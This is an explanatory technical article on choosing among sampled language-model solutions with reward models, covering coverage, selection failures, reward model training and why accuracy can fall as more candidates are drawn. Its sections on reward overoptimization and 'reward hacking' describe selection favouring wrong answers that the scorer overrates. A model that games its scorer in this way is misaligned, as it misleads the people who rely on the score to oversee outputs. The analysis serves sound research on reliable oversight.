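# Choosing among candidate solutions with a reward model, and where it fails: unfamiliar and very hard problems

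## What best-of-N selection does and what it depends on

Best-of-N selection is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. A language model that samples its text gives different answers to the same question on different tries, some better than others. Best-of-N draws N candidate solutions to one problem from this model, called the generator, scores each of them, and returns the one with the highest score. The scores come from a reward model, a second model that takes a problem and a candidate solution and outputs a number meant to track how correct or good the solution is.

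The result depends on whether the generator produces a correct solution within N tries and whether the reward model then ranks a correct solution first. Either step can fail while the other works, and both are less reliable on unfamiliar or very hard problems. Most published measurements come from small open models on school and competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check. They illustrate the mechanism well, but the percentages may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of work.

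### One problem from start to finish

In one problem from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The task is to find Jeff's share, which is 80 dollars, leaving 20 for Brad. Suppose a model generates four candidate solutions. The reasoning below follows solutions from the paper, but the scores are invented for illustration.

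| Candidate | Reasoning | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brad gets x, so 5x = 100 and x = 20 | 80 | 0.91 |
| 2 | Sets up 5x = 100, then slips and writes x = 25 | 100 | 0.74 |
| 3 | Gives Brad the whole 100 dollars and multiplies by 4 | 400 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Makes the same slip as candidate 2 in other words | 100 | 0.69 |

Best-of-N returns candidate 1, which is right. Majority vote, also called self-consistency, ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer, here 100. It needs no reward model, but it needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers much better than proofs or essays. It also fails whenever the generator's most common answer is wrong. Best-of-N can return an answer that only one candidate reached, which is its main advantage over voting but also its main weakness, because a single badly scored candidate can spoil the result. If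 candidate 2 had scored 0.95, best-of-N would have returned 100.

In their experiments, Cobbe and colleagues normally drew 100 candidates per problem. Their reward model, called a verifier, estimated the probability that each solution was correct. On the Jeff and Brad problem, the system with 175 billion parameters returned 80. The system with 6 billion returned 400, the solution that gives Brad all the money, so that solution must have scored highest in its pool. We can't tell from the returned answer alone whether another candidate in that pool reached 80.

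### Origins, and the connection to oversight

Best-of-N selection in its present form goes back to work at OpenAI on learning from human judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used best-of-N as a simple way to optimize a score and see how far the summaries improved. Selecting by the reward model improved the summaries more than selecting by ROUGE, an older automatic measure that compares a summary with a human-written one.

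In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by browsing the web. They drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 to the same 175-billion-parameter model's unselected answers 68% of the time. When the generator was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its answers only 58% of the time. Selection needed no further training of the generator but used more computation for every question.

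In early work on mathematics, Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter generator with a reward model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once. They compared the gain to a thirtyfold increase in model size.

These results matter for oversight, the problem of keeping AI outputs in line with what people want when people cannot inspect them all. A learned score is unnecessary where a program can check correctness directly. But most practical settings have no such check, as Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, and a learned score has become the standard substitute. The reward model then replaces a human judge, who cannot read a hundred solutions to every problem. Stiennon and colleagues gave a harder version of this problem as a reason for their research: on some tasks,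 people cannot easily evaluate even one output. Because the user sees only the top-scoring candidate, any kind of mistake that the reward model overrates is the kind most likely to reach them.

### Coverage, and the two ways to fail

The solve rate, written p, is the probability that one candidate from the generator is correct on a given problem. A single draw fails with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one correct candidate is

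1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each sampled solution is independently correct with probability p = 0.1, a pool of N = 50 samples has about a 99.5% chance of containing at least one correct solution.

Coverage, also called pass@k or test@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. Its expected value comes from applying the formula to each problem's solve rate and averaging the results. Applying the formula to the average solve rate gives the wrong answer. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0. The average is again 0.1, but coverage is about 50% at N = 50 and cannot go higher. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder form of this in real data. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts.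 The average over problems improved much more slowly because a small group of problems had tiny solve rates.

The formula also assumes that the draws vary. At a sampling temperature of zero, the generator repeats its most likely text, so fifty candidates are no better than one. Cobbe and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained the generator for many passes over the same problems. Its single-answer accuracy held up far better than its coverage at 100 candidates, so they stopped after two passes.

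Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer, so a solution that reaches it by faulty reasoning still adds to coverage. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing has a solve rate of 25%, and twenty guesses give coverage above 99%. High coverage on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the generator can solve the problems.

Oracle selection always picks a correct candidate if there is one. Its accuracy equals coverage by definition, so coverage is the upper limit for any real selector on the same pool. Real selectors can fall far below that limit. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark of competition questions. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 candidates to 98.44% at 10,000. They also tested majority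 voting and selection with a reward model, and the method whose accuracy improved most over that range went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Those figures separate two kinds of failure that both produce a wrong answer. In a generation failure, the pool contains no correct candidate, while in a selection failure it contains one but the selector returns a wrong one. With 100 candidates, about 17% of the problems were generation failures and about 42% were selection failures for that method. With 10,000, the shares were under 2% and about 57%, so the extra sampling had turned almost all of the generation failures into selection failures. Fixing a generation failure requires more candidates or a better generator, and no reward model can repair it. In a selection failure, the correct solution is already in the pool, so improving the selector is more useful.

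A reliable checker largely eliminates the second kind of failure. Brown and colleagues sampled repeatedly from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with test suites, and ran the tests to check the candidate solutions. The share of faults solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, put the two stages into one expression. Let A(k) be the probability that the selector returns a correct candidate when exactly k of the N are correct. Then

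accuracy on the problem = sum over k of [probability that exactly k of N are correct] × A(k).

The generator determines the first factor and the selector determines the second. With oracle selection, A(k) is 1 whenever k is at least 1, so the sum reduces to the coverage formula. With random selection, A(k) is k/N, so the sum reduces to p for any N. More candidates therefore don't help if the reward model's scores carry no information, and if the scores favour wrong solutions, the result can be worse than a single draw.

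Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct candidate scores above every wrong one. If each candidate has probability p = 0.1 of being correct and N = 50, there will be about 5 correct candidates and 45 wrong ones. A reward model that scores correct solutions higher on average can still select a wrong one, because a single wrong candidate that it overrates can score above all the correct ones.

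### Three senses of out-of-distribution

Data are out-of-distribution for a reward model when they are unlike its training data. Since a reward model takes both a problem and a solution as input, the unfamiliar part can be the kind of problem, the generator that produced the solutions, or one unusual candidate in an otherwise ordinary pool.

The most obvious case is a new kind of problem, as when someone uses a reward model trained on mathematics to rank arguments in law or biology. *ContextPRM* (2025) starts from the premise that process reward models, which score a solution step by step, generalise poorly across subjects because the signs of correctness they learn are specific to one domain. In October 2026, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* still cited inaccurate scores on complex and out-of-distribution tasks as its reason for modelling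 uncertainty. But a change of subject does not always cause failure. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, trained only on Reddit posts, agreed with human labellers about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%).

The generator may also be new to the reward model even when the problems are familiar. Another model's solutions can differ in length, notation, the size of their steps and the kinds of mistakes they contain. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) expect a reward model to score more accurately if it was trained on the generator's own solutions rather than another model's. In their tests on competition mathematics, process reward models transferred poorly between generators and between tasks. Training a reward model for every generator is expensive, so people who download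 a ready-made one are usually using a model trained on another generator's solutions.

Odd candidates are easier to overlook, because they can appear even when the problems and the generator are the same as in training. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe reward models as reasonable approximations on typical solutions. As N grows, selection more often picks atypical ones, whose high scores may come from formatting or other surface patterns. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is an atypical wrong solution that the reward model greatly overrates. By the coverage formula, a pool of 4 contains such a candidate about 0.4% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time. The reward model's average error on ordinary solutions would barely reflect this mistake. Sampling more candidates makes the pool more likely to contain a correct solution but also an overrated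 wrong one, which is one reason accuracy can fall as N grows.

### What makes a problem very hard

A problem is very hard for a given generator if the generator's solve rate on it is close to zero, so a problem that is very hard for a small model may be routine for a larger one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated the solve rate on each MATH question from 2,048 samples and sorted the questions into five equal groups. These groups were better than the benchmark's hand-assigned difficulty levels at predicting where extra computation would help.

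Equal groups also have a drawback, because one group is always the hardest, however strong the generator is. Liu and colleagues noted that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of the benchmark, more than 80% of the time. They used fixed thresholds instead and called a problem hard when the solve rate was between 0 and 10%. That range is still too wide here. With 50 candidates, at least one is almost certain to be correct if the solve rate is 10%, but the chance is under 5% if the rate is 0.1%. What counts as close to zero depends on N, so a practical test is N × p, the expected number of correct candidates. When it is well below 1, most pools contain no correct candidate.

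The true solve rate can be above zero even when the measured rate is zero. If all 2,048 samples are wrong, the true rate could be as high as about 0.15%, and at that rate 10,000 candidates would almost certainly include a correct one.

A problem that is hard for the generator may not be hard for the reward model, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. For example, factoring a large number is slow, but multiplying the proposed factors to check them is quick. Conversely, a generator may solve a problem on most tries and still make mistakes that are hard to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models, each as both generator and checker, on problems from mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They found that strong generators' errors were harder to detect than weak generators' errors. The checkers were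 ordinary language models that wrote out an assessment and a verdict, so the results may apply less exactly to reward models that output only a score.

The same experiments suggest that the two kinds of difficulty often coincide. Zhou and colleagues ranked problems by the average solve rate across all the generators, and the checkers accepted correct solutions less often on the harder ones. The checkers' ability to reject wrong solutions did not change consistently with difficulty. When a problem is hard in both ways, a checker is therefore less likely to accept the few correct candidates and no better at rejecting the many wrong ones.

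## Choosing a reward model and turning its output into one score

Most reward models are language models adapted to output a score or a verdict on a solution. Reward models differ in the labels they learn from and in how their output becomes a single number. Both affect which wrong solutions get high scores.

### Scoring a whole solution

A preference model learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one better than the other. If r⁺ is its score for the better solution and r⁻ its score for the worse one, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is

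−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the better solution leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score on a problem doesn't change it. The scores can therefore rank candidates for one problem, but a score of 3 has no fixed meaning, and scores on different problems may not be comparable.

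The pairs can come from people's choices, as in the early work on summaries, or from an answer checker. *AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sampled solutions from 14 language models and paired those that matched a reference answer with those that didn't. Answer checkers sometimes reject a correct answer because of its form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. To avoid training on these mistakes, *AceMath* ranked the solutions with an existing reward model and took its incorrect examples from the low-scoring ones.

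An outcome reward model needs only a label for each solution, y = 1 if the final answer is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. The usual version outputs a score s between 0 and 1 and learns by binary cross-entropy:

−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)].

A score of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 if the solution is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. Training pushes the score towards the probability that the answer is correct, at least for solutions like those in the training data. Both of these models are called discriminative because they output a number directly.

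Final-answer labels are easy to collect, but they mark faulty reasoning as correct when it reaches the right answer. A reward model trained on them can also use any feature that separates right from wrong answers in its training samples, even one unrelated to the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the generator could still select well, and suspected that it often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". When they had few training problems, selection didn't help, which they attributed to the reward model overfitting to the correct answers.

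The choice between these two losses seems to matter less than the data. In the AceMath experiments, the 72-billion-parameter reward model averaged 69.53% at best-of-8 across seven benchmarks with a Bradley-Terry loss and 68.66% with cross-entropy. Oracle selection would have averaged 77.21%.

### Scoring each step

A discriminative process reward model gives a score after every step, based on the problem and the solution so far. Its loss averages the cross-entropy over the steps up to and including the first wrong one, or over all steps if none is wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stopped labelling at the first error, partly to limit the labelling work. When the answer isn't known, a labeller has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

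Step labels help most where wrong solutions are common. On a hard problem, nearly every sampled solution contains an error, so labeling a solution "wrong" adds little information, while a step label shows where the error is. Lightman and colleagues' process model, which was trained on step labels, picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems when choosing from 1,860 candidates per problem. It beat their outcome model at every number of candidates, but the two models had different training data. In a smaller experiment with identical training solutions, step labels still led to better selection than labels on whole solutions.

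When labeling stops at the first error, the model gets no labels for the steps after it, so its scores for those steps are extrapolations. This matters when a solution later corrects the error.

### Where step labels come from

People are the most direct source of step labels. PRM800K, released by Lightman and colleagues, has about 800,000 of them on 75,000 solutions. Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions before starting, so the two could still disagree on some steps. The instructions also allowed labellers to accept a step only if its computations were easy to verify, so a correct step that was hard to check counted as negative. A reward model trained on such labels may give low scores to the unusual steps that a very hard problem requires.

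Rollouts avoid human labelling but need problems with known answers. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many completions reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight completions per step. The step's soft label is the share of completions that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any succeed.

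These labels measure whether the completing model can reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. If the model succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step, all eight completions fail about 66% of the time, giving the step a hard label of 0. If it recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step gets a label of 1 about 57% of the time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this overrating of wrong steps, caused by the model correcting itself, as a main source of noise. On very hard problems, correct steps are likely to be mislabeled more often, because even a good start rarely leads to a correct answer.

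A third source is another language model that judges each step. This can work without known answers, but the reward model learns the judge's mistakes, along with the standards set by the judge's instructions. *VersaPRM* (2025) told its labelling model to mark a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to verify, much as the PRM800K instructions told human labellers. It also allowed a good step to correct an earlier mistake, which the usual training rule does not.

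Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared the three sources using 7-billion-parameter reward models. They measured best-of-8 accuracy and performance on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The F1 score below combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error (F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy |
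|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests, although the differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small. Majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Best-of-8 accuracy counts only final answers, so it doesn't reward rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Best-of-N accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose a scorer when the reasoning must be sound.

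Combining label sources can remove some of the noise. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judging model agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on that subset found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

### Writing out a check before scoring

A generative reward model writes an assessment of the solution before it gives a verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained one by ordinary next-token prediction on examples of written checks, each ending in "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes" at the end, because the word alone would leave many candidates tied. Different checks of the same solution can reach different conclusions, so the final score is an average over M of them:

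score = (1/M) × the sum of P("Yes" | problem, solution, check i) over the M checks.

In one example, Tim cancels a 60-dollar cable package and subscribes to three streaming services. One costs 10 dollars, and the other two cost 10 dollars each, with a 20% discount for taking both. A candidate solution mistakes 10 dollars for the combined price of those two, so it counts 8 dollars for the pair instead of 16 and concludes that Tim saves 42 dollars instead of 34. A discriminative model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative model recalculated the price of the pair and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over 32 checks.

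Another language model usually writes the training checks, and the developers keep those whose verdict matches the known label. This filter is weak because a faulty check can still pass by guessing, which gives the right verdict half the time. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues reduced the problem by showing a reference solution to the model that wrote the checks.

A generative process model judges the steps in order, stops at the first error and ends with "Yes" only if every step passed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, kept a check as training data for this model only if all its step verdicts matched the labels. On data from 14 subject areas, this left about 94,000 checks, compared with 172,000 for the generative outcome model. The filter removed long solutions in particular. The generative outcome model was the most reliable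 scorer overall in those subjects.

### Combining the step scores

A discriminative process model scores each step of a solution, but best-of-N needs a single score for the whole solution. The three common rules are to multiply the step scores, take the lowest, or take the last. The table applies these rules to three solutions to the earlier problem, in which Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much. Each solution has four steps, and the scores are again invented.

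| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sets up 5x = 100, finds x = 20, checks the total and answers 80 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| B: sets up 5x = 100, writes x = 25, notices that the total is wrong and corrects x to 20, then answers 80 | 0.95, 0.10, 0.85, 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| C: splits the money into four parts, makes each 25, gives Brad one and answers 75 | 0.60, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

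With all three in the pool, every rule returns a correct answer. If the pool contains only B and C, the product and the minimum select C, which is wrong, while the last score selects B. The last score works here because the model scores B's last step high after the correction. A model trained only on steps up to the first error might score that step low as well.

Multiplying the step scores is the natural rule if each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps were. It also penalises length, since five steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.77 and twenty multiply to 0.36. Lightman and colleagues noted a slight bias against long solutions but found little difference in accuracy between the product (78.2%) and the minimum (77.6%).

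A model trained on rollouts needs a different rule, because each of its scores already estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. If the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the model's final estimate is 0.9, but multiplying them gives 0.11 because it counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for rollout-trained models, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a judging model.

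Recent papers combine scores in different ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of models trained as binary classifiers and takes the minimum for models that output real-valued scores. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), using the last score was only marginally better than using the product when choosing among eight candidates. *PRISM* (2026) combines the share of steps judged correct with a separate verdict on the final answer, so that the score is below 0.3 if the verdict is negative and at least 0.5 if it is positive. Someone using a ready-made model should start with the rule its developers used and compare it with the alternatives on a small set of problems with known answers.

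Solutions like B make it unclear what the score should measure. Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. They counted it as a failure when a reward model rejected one of these solutions, and process models did especially badly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues instead counted it as a success when a reward model found the wrong step in this kind of solution. Neither treatment is right for all of these solutions, because some correct their mistake and others reach the right answer by luck.

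Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model corrections explicitly. For each step, their reward model estimates the probability a that it breaks valid reasoning and the probability b that it repairs invalid reasoning. If v is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the new value is

v × (1 − a) + (1 − v) × b.

Suppose solution B starts at 0.95. If its second step has a = 0.9 and b = 0, the value falls to about 0.10. If the correction then has a = 0.05 and b = 0.85, the value rises to 0.86. The solution's score is its value after the last step. Removing the possibility of repair lowered average best-of-N accuracy on MATH problems from 74.4% to 73.6%. Training on final-answer labels alone gave 74.2%, so the step labels improved selection only slightly, although they clearly improved the model's ability to find errors.

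### Data, cost and what the score rewards

| Reward model | Labels it needs | Cost per candidate | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Better and worse solutions to the same problem | One pass through the model | Features that the preferred solutions share |
| Discriminative outcome model | Right or wrong final answers | One pass | Features that accompany right answers |
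| Discriminative process model | Step labels up to the first error | One pass for all steps | Steps like those the labellers accepted or, with rollouts, steps from which the completing model succeeded |
| Generative outcome model | Final-answer labels and written checks | M written checks | Checks that end in "Yes" |
| Generative process model | Step labels and written checks of each step | M written checks | Checks that find no wrong step |

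Generative reward models use much more compute than discriminative ones. Scoring 64 candidates takes 64 passes with a discriminative model, while a generative model that checks each candidate 32 times has to write 2,048 checks, generating each one token by token.

Lee and colleagues recommend a discriminative process model when solutions are short, step labels are clean and answers must come quickly. For long solutions that often recover from errors, they recommend a generative outcome model, or a discriminative one if computation is limited. They tested reward models of up to 14 billion parameters on questions with checkable answers, so their advice is a starting point for other settings.

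### Why a low training loss does not protect the top of the pool

All these losses are averages over the training data, so a low loss doesn't rule out the rare, greatly overrated wrong solutions described earlier. For cross-entropy, we can calculate the most there could be. A wrong solution with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 4.6. If the average loss on wrong solutions is 0.05, up to 0.05/4.6, or about 1.1%, of them could score at least 0.99. At that rate, a pool with 100 independently drawn wrong candidates would contain at least one of these about two thirds of the time. This is the worst case that the average allows, and a real model may do better. For solutions unlike the training data, even the average loss may be much higher.

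The choice of training examples can reduce or worsen this problem. Lightman and colleagues deliberately gave their labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly. In a simulation with smaller models, they estimated that this made labelling 2.6 times as efficient. AceMath draws its wrong examples from the low-scoring end, which avoids mislabelled answers but leaves out many of the convincing mistakes that a selector most needs to reject.

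Step labels sometimes reduce the risk. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues' outcome model became slightly less accurate as the number of candidates grew, while their process model did not. But a process model can fail in the same way. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tested a small process model trained with cross-entropy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, and its accuracy fell from 43.62% with 8 candidates to 29.54% with 128.

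## Choosing N: why more candidates can lower accuracy

Cobbe and colleagues found early evidence, on grade-school word problems, that best-of-N can get worse with more candidates. When they varied the number of candidates that their 6-billion-parameter reward model ranked, accuracy rose up to about 400 per problem and then started to fall. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the reward model scores highly, and that this risk comes to outweigh the benefit of searching. They usually used 100 candidates, which captured most of the gain with a modest amount of computation.

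### Gao's law and the distance from the generator

Measuring this effect over a wide range of N takes many quality judgements. To avoid collecting them from people, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality of an answer. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that the gold model had labelled. The smaller models selected answers, and the gold model scored the ones they selected.

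They described the strength of selection by how far it moves the output away from what the generator would normally write. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected solution, take the logarithm of its probability under best-of-N divided by its probability under the generator, then average over the selected solutions. It is zero at N = 1 and grows with N, but never exceeds

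log N − (N − 1)/N,

where log is the natural logarithm. The bound is 3.62 for N = 100 and 8.21 for N = 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in candidates only slightly more than doubles it.

The derivation ranks each possible solution by u, the share of the generator's solutions that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, u has density N × u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected solutions gives the formula.

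Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had long treated it as exact. If a generator has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely output is much smaller than 1. Long written solutions usually meet this condition because any particular text is very improbable, but short answers may not.

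Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the divergence, which they calculated from N with the formula. The gold reward then followed

gold reward = d × (a − b × d),

measured from the generator's average. The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b). They proposed this law after seeing results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still fitted.

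Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2, values invented for illustration. The gold reward is 1.18 at N = 100, peaks at 1.25 near N = 1,400 and falls to 1.22 at N = 10,000. The curve is flat around its peak because d grows slowly with N. On a curve like this, choosing an N several times too large wastes computation but lowers the average gold reward only slightly.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so selection could go further before quality fell. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues attributed b mainly to selected answers drifting from the reward model's training data. But their judge was a reward model, and their tasks were general instructions rather than problems with checkable answers, so the law doesn't directly predict accuracy.

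We can't tell from the divergence alone whether a particular selector will fail, because the bound is the same for a perfect reward model and a useless one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that some errors are harmless, such as a constant added to every score. The effect of the errors depends on which solutions receive them.

### The best correct score against the best wrong score

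Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-N by comparing M_c, the highest score among the roughly Np correct candidates, with M_w, the highest score among the roughly N(1 − p) wrong ones. Selection succeeds when M_c is greater than M_w.

When N is small, the outcome depends mostly on ordinary scores. Let q be the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. With two candidates, selection succeeds if both are correct, or if exactly one is correct and it scores higher. The accuracy is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)q, and the change from a single draw is

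p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

A second candidate helps whenever q is above one half. If the scores of correct and incorrect solutions are both normally distributed, q is above one half exactly when correct solutions have the higher average score.

When N is large, only the upper tails matter. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly

μ + σ × √(2 log m).

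The mean contributes a fixed amount to the maximum score, while the spread contributes more as the number of draws grows. If wrong solutions have a lower average score but a wider spread than correct ones, their maximum is lower at first but eventually exceeds that of the correct solutions. This leads to four patterns for normally distributed scores.

| Higher average score | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows |
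|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | Correct solutions, or equal | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong solutions | Correct solutions | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong solutions | Wrong solutions, or equal | Falls towards 0% |

When correct solutions have the higher average score and wrong ones the wider spread, a small trial gives a misleadingly good impression. Accuracy improves from 1 candidate to 2, and perhaps to 50, but this doesn't predict what happens at 5,000. Yano and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only for this pattern. If wrong solutions have the higher average and correct ones the wider spread, a small trial can instead be misleadingly discouraging, because accuracy recovers only at larger N.

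The argument does not require normally distributed scores, because extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, covers most continuous distributions, including those with heavier tails or an upper limit. If scores lie between 0 and 1, for example, the chosen candidate comes from the group whose top score is closer to 1.

### Estimating the turning point

For the rise-and-fall pattern, a rough turning point comes from setting the two maxima equal and using the same N for both groups:

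μ_c + σ_c √(2 log N) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log N).

Solving for N gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

With σ_c = 1.0 and σ_w = 1.3, the fraction is 1/(2 × 0.09) = 5.56 and n* is about 259 if correct solutions score 1.0 higher on average. If they score only 0.5 higher, n* is about 4. The estimate is also sensitive to the spreads, so small errors in measuring them can change the recommended N by orders of magnitude. With a mean gap of 1.0, changing σ_w from 1.3 to 1.2 raises n* to about 270,000, and changing it to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7.

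This is a leading-order estimate, which keeps only the fastest-growing term for each maximum, so it is unreliable at small N. For 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, the term √(2 log m) gives 3.03, while the true average maximum is about 2.51. A result such as n* = 4 therefore suggests that adding candidates may start to lower accuracy early, but it is too rough to justify drawing exactly four. Yano and colleagues set a minimum of 32 candidates for the stopping rule they built on this formula.

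The estimate also leaves out the solve rate. To include it, use Np draws for the correct group and N(1 − p) for the wrong group:

μ_c + σ_c √(2 log(Np)) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 log(N(1 − p))).

With a mean gap of 1.0 and spreads of 1.0 and 1.3, a solve rate of 0.5 moves the crossing to about 517. A solve rate of 0.9 moves it to about a million, because few wrong candidates are available to produce an extreme score. At 0.1, there is no crossing, because the wrong group's approximate maximum score is higher from the start. Yano and colleagues found that correcting for the solve rate made very little difference to accuracy in their stopping rule, so they left it out. On a single problem with a low solve rate, the correction can determine whether there is a crossing at all.

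Even the corrected crossing is not the best N. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for selecting the top score from independent candidates:

accuracy = N × p × the average of H(s)^(N−1) over the scores s of correct solutions,

where H(s) is the probability that a random candidate scores below s. Each correct candidate wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, and there are N chances for this to happen. The table applies the formula to the same example, with a mean gap of 1.0 and spreads of 1.0 and 1.3.

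| N | Accuracy, p = 0.5 | Accuracy, p = 0.1 | Coverage, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 68% | 18% | 34% |
| 16 | 71% | 21% | 81% |
| 64 | 69% | 21% | 99.9% |
| 256 | 64% | 17% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 8% | 100% |

At p = 0.5, accuracy peaks near N = 16, far below the estimate of n* = 259. Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which the highest score among wrong candidates catches up with the highest among correct ones, not as the exact best N, although it agreed well with the observed peak in their simulations. In this example, accuracy starts falling while the best correct candidate still usually scores higher than the best wrong one. Drawing 256 candidates, as the formula suggests, would take 16 times the computation of drawing 16 and lower accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

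At p = 0.1, selection accuracy never rises much above 21%, even though almost every pool of 64 candidates contains a correct solution. By N = 10,000, selection is less accurate than picking a candidate at random.

### Precision at each score

The same calculation works without assuming any particular distribution. Divide the scores into bands, and let the precision of a band be the share of its candidates that are correct. If R_b is the probability that a random candidate falls in band b or lower, the highest score in the pool falls in band b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. With ties broken at random,

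accuracy = sum over bands of (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × precision of band b.

Suppose 80% of candidates get low scores, 19% get middling scores and 1% get very high scores. Of the low-scoring candidates, 5% are correct, compared with 40% of the middling ones and only 10% of the very high-scoring ones, perhaps because most of the highest scores go to one kind of wrong solution that the reward model overrates.

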